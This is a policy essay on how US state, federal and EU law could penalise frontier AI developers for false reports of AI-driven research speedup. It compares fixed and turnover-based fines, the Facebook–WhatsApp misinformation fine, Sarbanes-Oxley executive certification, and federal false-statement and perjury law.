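SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024). Early versions required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents in the venture capital industry warned that developers could go to jail. Wiener replied that perjury would require a deliberate lie.

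He removed the perjury clause that August. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, but a false statement would have led to civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly objecting that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. SB 53 has no similar requirement for a signed statement, although that requirement was not his main objection to the earlier bill.

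The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly in response to the dispute, bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. In SB 53, the California Legislature declared that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that the government and the public needed mandatory, standardized and objective reports. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

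Even so, SB 53 became milder before it passed. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Other amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm. The good-faith exception is sensible because nobody can measure a figure such as research speedup exactly.

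The tenfold cut in the maximum penalty is harder to justify on that basis, because a developer whose estimate was reasonable would owe nothing under either cap.

New York made the same cut later in the process. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law also dropped a requirement for third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York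 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported.

Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a good reason to write clearer definitions, but it doesn't explain why the fines had to fall by 90%. Matching California makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states. It also means that, for any company New York can fine, the cap is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for a first violation and less than 0.6% for each later one.

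### The federal bills

Congress is considering three bills that would give the federal government much more power over frontier developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version set duties by developer size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that it was also meant to avoid a patchwork of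 state rules. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, the draft's sponsors promised civil penalties but gave no amounts and mentioned no signed certification. Jacobs argued that no industry should police itself. Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, emphasized clear rules and outside checks on companies' work.

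Materiality would be much easier to prove if a regulator could block a model's release. If the regulator used speedup figures to decide whether a model was safe to release, a false figure could directly change its decision. It could also refuse to approve a model until the developer had answered its questions, which a state attorney general cannot do under current laws. But the same power would give developers a stronger reason to understate their figures. A company that expects a true figure to delay its next model by several months could lose far more than $1 million by reporting it.

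None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the state bans on false statements could remain in force alongside a federal system. A developer might then have to report the same figure to several governments. If the agencies were allowed to compare their files, they could all use any difference between the developer's answers as evidence.

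## Fines tied to turnover: the EU AI Act and Facebook's 2017 fine

The EU AI Act ties its maximum fines to a company's turnover, or revenue. It applies to "providers", companies that develop an AI model and put it on the EU market. Under Article 101, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the American state laws.

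### What Article 101 punishes

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider: breaking the Act's rules, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Mishandling a request covers both not responding and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

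This wording fits a false speedup figure better than the American bans do, because the figure doesn't have to concern catastrophic risk and the article doesn't use the word "materially". "Incomplete" also covers omissions. If the Commission asked a developer for all its internal estimates of research speedup, and the developer sent one of 1.5 but left out one of 3, the answer would be incomplete.

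But the Commission has to request the information first, so this ground for a fine would probably not cover a false number in a blog post. The Commission can request information that it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act. A developer might object that the pace of its research has nothing to do with compliance, but the objection would be weaker for the most capable models, because their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks.

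The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that made an honest mistake should not be fined. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Act sets a higher maximum fine for lying to the Commission about a general-purpose model than for giving false information to a national authority. Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, caps the fine for misinforming a national authority at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

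### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later date, August 2027, for models on sale before August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 101.

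On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could cost a developer more than the fine if it earns most of its money from one family of models.

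The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 yet. Mätzler's review of the first four months, published on December 2, describes the requests and some new complaint channels but mentions no fine. That is not surprising, since the Commission took almost eleven months to fine Facebook in a much simpler case.

The number of inspectors may be a bigger problem than the size of the maximum fine. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They would have years to work on a case under draft rules from October, which would set a five-year limit for imposing fines. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

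### What Facebook said about WhatsApp

The Commission has already fined a technology company for giving it false information, under a rule that caps fines at a percentage of turnover. In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for more than $19 billion. When the Commission reviewed the deal, one of its concerns was that Facebook might merge the two sets of users into a single, much larger network. To do that automatically, Facebook would have to match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook users.

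Facebook told the Commission twice that it could not reliably link Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, first in its merger notification form and again on September 23, 2014, in reply to a written question. It explained that it identified people by a Facebook ID while WhatsApp used phone numbers, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*. Users would have had to link their accounts by hand, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Other companies disputed Facebook's claim, but the Commission accepted it and approved the merger ten days after the written reply.

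In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start linking users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it at the time (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017).

The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* shows that Facebook raised the subject itself before WhatsApp's announcement, although Bird & Bird thought the Commission had reopened the matter on the basis of public sources. On June 30, 2016, Facebook gave the Commission a paper about planned product improvements that relied on a form of user matching. Facebook said this matching "was not widely available in 2014", which does not mean it was impossible then. The Commission demanded information on July 28 and had internal documents by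 mid-August. In March 2017, Facebook admitted that its answers had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent.

Facebook was caught because it later did what it had said it could not do. A developer that understated its research speedup might never expose itself this way. It could report a speedup of 1.5, release better models every few months, and attribute the improvement to its larger budget. However, the Commission obtained Facebook's internal documents about two weeks after demanding information, which is encouraging for a regulator that already has a specific suspicion.

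The Commission originally alleged that Facebook had acted "intentionally or at least negligently", but found only that the company had been at least negligent. It did so even though it had also found that staff knew about the matching and that the company knew why the question mattered. To prove intent, the Commission would presumably have had to show that the people who filled in the form knew what the engineers knew. The same problem could easily arise at an AI developer, where researchers make the estimates and lawyers write the reports. A rule that covers negligence makes the company responsible for ensuring that the researchers and lawyers talk to each other.

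### How the Commission reached €110 million

The EU's merger rules allow a fine of up to 1% of turnover for each piece of false information. The Commission counted two infringements, one for the form and one for the written reply. Facebook's turnover in 2016 was almost $28 billion, so the maximum fine was about $280 million for each infringement, or $560 million in total. The Commission imposed a fine worth roughly $122 million at the time, or about 0.44% of turnover.

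The Commission considered the nature, gravity and duration of the infringements, and called them serious because they had kept it from having all the relevant information. It gave Facebook credit for admitting the breach and giving up its rights to a hearing and to see the case file, which it counted as cooperation. Agence Europe's *Facebook fined €110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp* estimated that a fine of the full 1% of turnover would have been twice as large.

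Facebook had to pay even though its false answer didn't change the result. In 2014 the Commission had also assessed the merger on the assumption that matching was possible, and had found no problem. The duty to give correct information applies regardless of the outcome, so a company can't escape a fine by arguing that the regulator would have made the same decision anyway. Under the American state laws, a developer could at least try that argument.

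Critics thought Facebook's penalty was too light. IBTimes UK titled its article *Facebook fined equivalent of just four days' profit over WhatsApp deception*. The fine was also only about 0.6% of what Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp. The Commission can revoke a merger approval that it based on false information, but it left this one in place. In *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017), the European consumer organization BEUC regretted that the Commission had not gone further.

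Facebook's €110 million fine was still far larger than earlier fines. Until 2004, the merger rules capped fines at €50,000 per infringement. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017) lists fines imposed under that cap, including €50,000 for the drugmaker Sanofi, €40,000 for the airline KLM and two of €50,000 for Deutsche Post. Under the old cap, Facebook would have owed at most €100,000 for its two infringements, equal to about two minutes of its 2016 revenue.

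However, the Commission did not fine anyone for false information under the new ceiling until the Facebook case, thirteen years after the ceiling took effect. The lack of earlier fines could mean that the threat of a 1% fine kept companies honest, or that the Commission missed some lies.

### The same lie at different revenues

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (roughly, recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion in late November 2026. A $1 million fine would be 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois would be about half an hour of revenue. A 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

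The table compares Article 101 with a hypothetical fixed cap of €1 million, close to the American maximum for a first violation.

| Company's annual revenue | €1 million as a share of revenue | Article 101 ceiling | Ceiling as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 1% | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | 0.2% | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | 0.02% | €150 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | 0.002% | €1.5 billion | 3% |

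The €15 million alternative applies to companies with less than €500 million in revenue. It matters for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, because a fine of 3% of its revenue would be tiny. Such a company would owe nothing under the American laws.

Article 101 bases the EU ceiling on the previous year's turnover, so fast growth makes the ceiling a smaller share of current revenue. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, 3% of the old figure is 1% of the new one.

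Fines also tend to be well below the ceiling. If the Commission fined a company with $50 billion in revenue at 0.44%, the rate it applied to Facebook, the company would pay about $220 million. That is 220 times the American maximum for a first violation and about a seventh of what Article 101 allows.

### Arguments for fixed caps

A company can work out 3% of its turnover, so it can predict its maximum fine under a turnover-based cap as well as under a fixed one. It can't predict how much of the maximum a regulator will impose in either case. The American caps are not especially predictable either, since nobody knows how courts will count repeated statements. One argument for a fixed cap is that companies can budget for it and insure against it, and a small firm knows that one bad report won't ruin it. But if the fine is fixed at $1 million, a large developer can treat it as the price of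 filing a false number.

Defenders of fixed caps also argue that a fine should match the harm. If two developers each report 1.5 when their best estimate is 3, they have misled the regulator equally. But if one earns $50 billion from AI and the other earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising, a ceiling of 3% of total revenue would cap their fines at $1.5 billion and $12 billion. This is a fair objection to the ceiling, but a regulator can account for it when setting the actual fine, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider proportionality.

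Apart from addressing harm, a fine should remove the incentive to lie, and a company's gain from lying usually grows with its business. If a false figure lets a developer avoid a one-month delay to its next model, that month is worth far more to a company with $50 billion in revenue than to one with $500 million. The fine needed to deter a developer also depends on the chance of being caught.

Revenue is an awkward basis for fining AI companies because many of them spend more than they earn, but profit would be a worse one. A company with $50 billion in revenue and $60 billion in costs would have to pay a $1.5 billion fine with its investors' money or from its research budget. If the fine were based on profit, though, the company would owe nothing in the years when it was spending most heavily on new models. A company that can raise enough money to cover a $10 billion loss can probably survive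 a $1.5 billion fine, and the regulator can ask for less if it can't.

For large developers, the turnover-based ceiling is the better choice. It allows a large fine for a deliberate lie, which a $1 million cap does not, and the regulator can still impose a small fine for a small offense. The main risk is that officials misuse the extra discretion, so the court's power to reduce a fine is important.

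### Daily fines and fines based on computing costs

Lawmakers could also make a fine grow with time. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, the fine for one violation would take four days to reach $1 million, the American states' maximum for a first violation. It would reach about $91 million, or 0.18% of $50 billion, after a year, and would take more than sixteen years to reach $1.5 billion.

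Daily fines work well when a company refuses to answer, because both sides know that the answer is missing and that the fine is growing. They put less pressure on a company that has filed a false figure and expects nobody to notice. They still give that company a reason to correct the figure sooner, as long as the correction stops the fine from growing and doesn't lead the regulator to charge for all the earlier days. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily amount.

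Another option is to base the fine on what a developer spends on computing power. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have capped the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million, even if the developer had no revenue.

Basing the maximum fine on a model's training cost suits heavily funded laboratories, but it works poorly for false speedup figures. A speedup figure describes a whole research program, so it isn't clear which model's training cost should count. And if AI does speed up a company's research, the company may find ways to train equally good models with less computing power, which would lower the maximum fine just as the speedup became more important to report. A maximum based on the company's total yearly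 spending on computing power would largely avoid both problems, though the regulator would have to check that figure too.

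## Executive certification: Sarbanes-Oxley and New York's cybersecurity rule

When a regulator fines a company for a false report, the shareholders pay, and the executives who approved the report may lose nothing. Certification requires a named executive to sign a statement that the report is accurate and take personal responsibility for it. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

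### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In November 2001 it cut almost $600 million from the profits it had reported since 1997, and a month later it filed for bankruptcy. WorldCom, a telephone company, paid other networks to carry its calls. It recorded billions of dollars of these fees as investments instead of expenses, which spread the cost over many years and made current profits look larger. In June 2002 it admitted to misstating $3.8 billion, and the total later grew to about $11 billion.

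Before Sarbanes-Oxley, US rules required the chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors to sign each annual report. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's chief executive, and Andrew Fastow, its finance chief, signed the company's report for 2000. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, and Scott Sullivan, its finance chief, signed that company's report for 2001. Both chief executives later said they had not known about the fraud. Skilling told Congress, "I am not an accountant," and Ebbers told a jury that he knew little about finance.

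Juries convicted both men of fraud under laws older than Sarbanes-Oxley, so claiming ignorance was an unreliable defense even before the act. But the verdicts did not come until 2005 and 2006, and prosecutors relied on Sullivan and Fastow, who had pleaded guilty, to testify against their former bosses.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer each to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

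An uninformed executive could truthfully sign all of that. Section 302 therefore also requires the two officers to state that they are responsible for the company's controls, that these controls are designed to bring important information to them, and that they have evaluated whether the controls work. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. An executive who says that nobody told them about a problem then has to explain why the controls failed.

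Section 404 requires managers to report every year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. These controls are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also record it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give its own opinion on the controls.

Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the two officers must repay their bonuses and other incentive pay for the 12 months after the false report came out, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. They must do so even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the auto parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to repay $2.8 million, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

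Section 906 adds a second certificate, with criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. If the executive does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The $5 million maximum for one executive is five times the most that California can fine a frontier developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

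### Passing the certificate down the company

Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the two top officers to sign. But a chief executive can't personally check thousands of accounting entries, so many companies ask division heads to certify their own numbers first, and the division heads often ask the managers below them to do the same.

At an AI developer, the chain of certifications for a research speedup figure might start with the person who ran the staff survey, who would certify that the reported median matches the answers. The head of computing would certify the usage records, and the head of research would certify the estimate. A lawyer would then certify that the filed figure is the one the head of research approved, and the chief executive would sign last.

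In the Facebook case, such a chain could have sent the company's answer about matching accounts to an engineering manager who knew it was wrong. The chain also leaves a record of who changed a number and when. It is much less useful if the people in it collude to lie, or if the chief executive uses their signatures as an excuse.

Richard Scrushy's trial involved both problems. Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and was the first chief executive tried on Sarbanes-Oxley charges. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew about the fraud. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, in a shareholder lawsuit with a lower standard of proof, a judge found him responsible and ordered him to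 pay almost $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone under section 906. They can usually charge the same conduct as securities fraud or wire fraud, neither of which depends on a certificate. Executives therefore have little reason to fear section 906 in particular, but the small number of cases doesn't show that their certificates are accurate.

### Evidence on accuracy

A month before Congress passed the act, the SEC ordered the top officers of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by August 14, 2002. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem used this order as a natural experiment in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* If certification gave investors new information, share prices should have risen when companies certified and fallen when others missed the deadline, but they did neither. Florida State University (2007) reported Haslem's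 explanation that the market had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad.

*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and found that certifying companies' shares did rise on average, after adjusting for market movements. Among 42 bank holding companies, the average gain was between 0.3% and 0.6%, and gains tended to be associated with features that make a bank hard for outsiders to assess. An AI developer's research is even harder to assess from outside, so a regulator might learn more from a signature on a speedup figure than investors learned from one on earnings. But share prices only measure what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

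Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004) studied company accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* and distinguished two ways to reach a profit target. In accrual manipulation, a company changes its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. In real manipulation, it changes its operations, for example by cutting research spending before the end of the year. Accrual manipulation rose from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real manipulation fell before 2002 and rose afterwards. Companies that only just reached important earnings targets showed the same switch.

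Other researchers dispute the switch. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* found that real manipulation fell after the reforms and stayed lower, while accrual manipulation dropped at first but returned to its old level in the long run. If that is right, the new rules made accounts more honest for a few years and then lost much of their effect.

Neither result isolates the effect of certification. Congress also created a new regulator for auditors in 2002, and the scandals had frightened investors and boards. There was no comparable group of large American companies whose executives did not have to certify their reports.

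India is a closer comparison. Companies tend to nudge a profit of, say, 197 million rupees up past 200 million, so reported profits have more zeros and fewer nines as their second digit than expected. After a 2013 law required executives to certify annual accounts, this pattern faded from annual profits but persisted in quarterly profits, which they did not have to certify. This is decent evidence that certification reduces small, deliberate adjustments, although the same law changed other things about annual accounts. We can learn little from it about large frauds.

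An AI developer could manipulate its speedup figure by picking a formula that gives a lower result, or it could change its behavior by running the staff survey a week before researchers get a stronger internal model. A certificate that covers only the arithmetic would miss the survey's timing, so it should also state when the company took its measurements and which models staff were using. A developer that stayed under a limit by actually slowing its research would be doing what the regulator wanted.

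### New York's cybersecurity certificates

Since 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rule, Part 500. The rule covers specific measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Since 2024, companies have had to either certify that they materially complied with the rule during the previous year or acknowledge that they did not. An acknowledgment must identify the requirements the company missed, describe the extent of the problem, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that the company has already fixed it. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must both sign. A certificate must be based on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance, and the company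 must keep those records for five years.

The department has punished several companies for certificates it found to be false or improper.

| Company | Year of settlement | Penalty | Problems behind the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | 2021 | $3 million | Incomplete multi-factor authentication; unreported breaches |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | 2021 | $1.8 million | Incomplete multi-factor authentication |
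| Carnival | 2022 | $5 million | Missing multi-factor authentication; late breach report; weak staff training |
| Robinhood Crypto | 2022 | $30 million | Weak cybersecurity and money-laundering controls |

Each penalty covers the underlying failures as well as the inaccurate certificate, so we can't tell how much of it was for the certificate. The department fined the companies, not the people who signed. Each penalty is larger than the $1 million maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

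The same department will receive frontier developers' internal-use summaries under the RAISE Act, and it could probably use its rulemaking power to require a certificate with them. The act's caps on fines would still apply.

The cybersecurity cases were also easier to prove than a false speedup figure would be, because an inspector can check whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in.

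### What an AI executive could truthfully certify

No honest executive could swear that a speedup is exactly 1.7. An executive could swear to facts about how the company arrived at 1.7, and an inspector could check most of them. A certificate might have five parts:

1. **Method.** "We estimate that AI multiplied the speed of our research by 1.7 between July and September, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.4. The attached method defines the baseline and covers every model our researchers used, including unreleased ones."
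2. **Records.** "We have kept the survey answers, activity logs, calculations and earlier drafts, and will keep them for five years."
3. **Controls.** "The researchers who made the estimate sent it to me directly. Nobody changed it afterward without recording the reason."
4. **Other estimates.** "We searched our planning documents, board papers and investor materials. I know of no other internal estimate for this period, apart from those listed here."
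5. **Planning assumption.** "Our latest plans for hiring and computing power assume a speedup of 1.8."

In the earlier example, the same records supported speedup estimates of both 1.24 and 1.90. Under this certificate, an executive could still report 1.24, but would have to list 1.90 if a planning team had calculated it. If the executive left it out, an investigator could prove the certificate false with the team's spreadsheet, without establishing the true speedup. For a criminal case, the investigator would also need evidence that the executive knew about the spreadsheet.

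The last part is for companies that avoid writing down an estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company is unlikely to commit that much money without some view of how fast its research will progress. Its planners may never have expressed that view as a speedup, though, so the form should also let them describe it in words.

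An executive who can't sign should have an honest alternative, as under Part 500. The company could state that it has no reliable estimate, explain why, and give a date by which it will have one. Otherwise, the easiest way to meet a deadline is to sign without knowing whether the report is accurate.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

Critics of certification worry that companies will find someone expendable to sign. A developer could appoint a "head of regulatory reporting" with no authority over research and blame that person if a reported number turned out to be false. To address this, Part 500 requires the highest-ranking executive to sign, and an AI rule could add the head of research. HealthSouth is still a discouraging example. The five finance chiefs who pleaded guilty were not scapegoats, since they had taken part in the fraud, but the jury acquitted the chief executive.

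A rule like section 304 would help here, because the chief executive would lose money after a false report even if nobody could prove that the executive knew it was false. But section 304 applies only when a company restates its accounts. If a similar rule applied whenever a developer corrected its speedup figure, the chief executive, who has the most power over the correction, would have a personal reason to oppose it. The rule should therefore apply only if the original error involved misconduct, and a prompt correction should reduce the amount the executive loses.

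The other complaint is that certification becomes routine and nobody reads the certificates. National Securities certified compliance before it had finished setting up multi-factor authentication, which suggests that executives can sign carelessly even when the facts are easy to check. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. However, honest executives may be more willing to volunteer, and signing no longer distinguishes them once everyone has to do it.

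The paperwork objection is strongest against a certificate that only promises accuracy, because an executive can sign it without doing anything. Before an executive signs the five-part version, someone has to search the planning documents and keep the drafts. This would take staff time every quarter, but a frontier developer can afford to pay for it, and the records would help an investigator even if the executive never read them.

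### Frontier developers on the stock market

Several frontier developers already have to follow Sarbanes-Oxley because they or their parent companies are publicly traded. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have done so for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), went public on June 12, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX spent $15.8 billion of its $18.4 billion in second-quarter capital spending on AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially submitted registration papers, but that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

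New public companies get extra time to comply with section 404. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A*, filed shortly before its listing, that its financial controls did not yet meet all of the section's standards. It could not rule out a material weakness because it had not yet fully documented or tested the controls. Its managers' first report on the controls and its auditor's first opinion are due with its second annual report, which should come out in early 2028. A company of that size that had not finished documenting its financial controls would probably need a year or two to build similar controls for a speedup figure.

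In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt newly public companies of any size from needing the auditor's opinion for at least five years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). Executives would still have to provide their own certificates. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that about 1,600 companies that now get an auditor's opinion would no longer need one.

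Those certificates cover a company's quarterly and annual reports to investors, including what the reports say about research, but not blog posts or confidential summaries for a state agency. If Anthropic told investors in an annual report that AI had doubled the pace of its research, its chief executive would have to certify that statement. Nobody would have to sign a confidential summary telling New York that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.5.

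The investor reports could still give a regulator a certified figure to compare with the confidential one. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement, the company's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors will therefore want to know how that plan is going.

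## Criminal liability for false statements and perjury

An executive can go to prison under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley for signing a false report, but that section covers only certain reports to investors. For reports to the federal government, prosecutors have two much broader laws in the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code). Section 1001 punishes false statements, and section 1621 punishes perjury. Each carries a maximum of five years in prison and would apply to a report about AI research without new legislation.

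### The two federal crimes

Doyle (2018), in *False Statements and Perjury*, a report for Congress, sets out what prosecutors must prove under section 1001:

- The statement was false.
- It concerned a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.
- It was material to an official decision.
- The speaker acted "knowingly and willfully", which means knowing that the statement was false (or deliberately avoiding finding out), intending to deceive, and knowing that this was unlawful.

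Section 1001 doesn't require an oath, a signature or a written document. If Congress set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, as all three federal bills propose, a deliberate lie to it would be a crime even if the new law had no penalties of its own. Section 1001 probably already covers figures that developers volunteer to CAISI, which is part of the same department, because it applies to voluntary statements as well as required ones.

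Perjury requires an oath or its equivalent. The U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter defines it as willfully stating, under oath, "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". The definition also covers written statements signed under penalty of perjury. The U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury*, section 1746 of Title 28, lets people use such a statement in place of most written oaths. The signer adds a dated line declaring "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", and needs no notary. According to the Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, an archived manual for prosecutors, the signer can face a perjury charge even if the law didn't require a sworn statement.

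| | Section 1001 | Section 1621 |
|---|---|---|
| Oath or penalty-of-perjury line | Not needed | Needed |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years (8 in terrorism and some sex-crime cases) | 5 years |
| Special rule of proof | None | Two witnesses, or one plus corroborating evidence |
| Convictions of companies | Yes | Rarely if ever |
| Effect of a later correction | No defense | No defense |

A company convicted of a felony can be fined but not imprisoned. Under the general federal sentencing rules, the maximum fine for a felony is $500,000 for a company and $250,000 for a person, or twice what the offender gained from the crime if that is more. If a false speedup figure let a developer release a model a month early, twice the gain could be far more than the $1 million maximum in the state AI laws. But prosecutors would have to prove how much the company gained, which could be as hard as proving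 that it lied.

### What swearing adds

Perjury carries no higher maximum sentence than a false statement under section 1001, and it is usually harder to prove. Under the two-witness rule, one person's word is not enough to show that a sworn statement was false. Documents can corroborate a single witness. For example, a prosecutor could use a planning spreadsheet with a different number from the one in the sworn report.

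An oath is useful mainly as evidence of the signer's state of mind. If a lawyer on the policy team emails a number to an agency, everyone involved can later say they thought of it as background information, but an executive who certified it under penalty of perjury can't easily say that. The risk of prosecution also gives the executive a reason to ask the research staff whether the number is right.

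Perjury law also suits speedup figures fairly well, because perjury depends on what the signer believed. The form should therefore have the executive swear that "1.4 is our best estimate" rather than that "our speedup is 1.4", since prosecutors could test only the first statement against internal documents.

### Bronston and the literally true answer

Samuel Bronston made films in Europe through a company that had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. The company later sought protection from its creditors, and at a hearing in 1966 a creditor's lawyer asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no, which was true. The lawyer then asked if he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he didn't mention his personal account in Geneva, which he had used for nearly five years.

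A jury convicted Bronston of perjury under section 1621, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 1973. The statute punishes people for stating what they don't believe, and Bronston believed what he said, though he had implied something false. The Court thought the lawyer questioning him should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

Bronston v. United States does not protect a developer that reports a false number. The trial judge had compared Bronston to someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison, doubting that an understated number given in answer to a specific question about quantity could be called even "technically true". If a form asks for the company's best estimate of its research speedup, and the company writes 1.4 when its estimate is 2, it has made a false statement.

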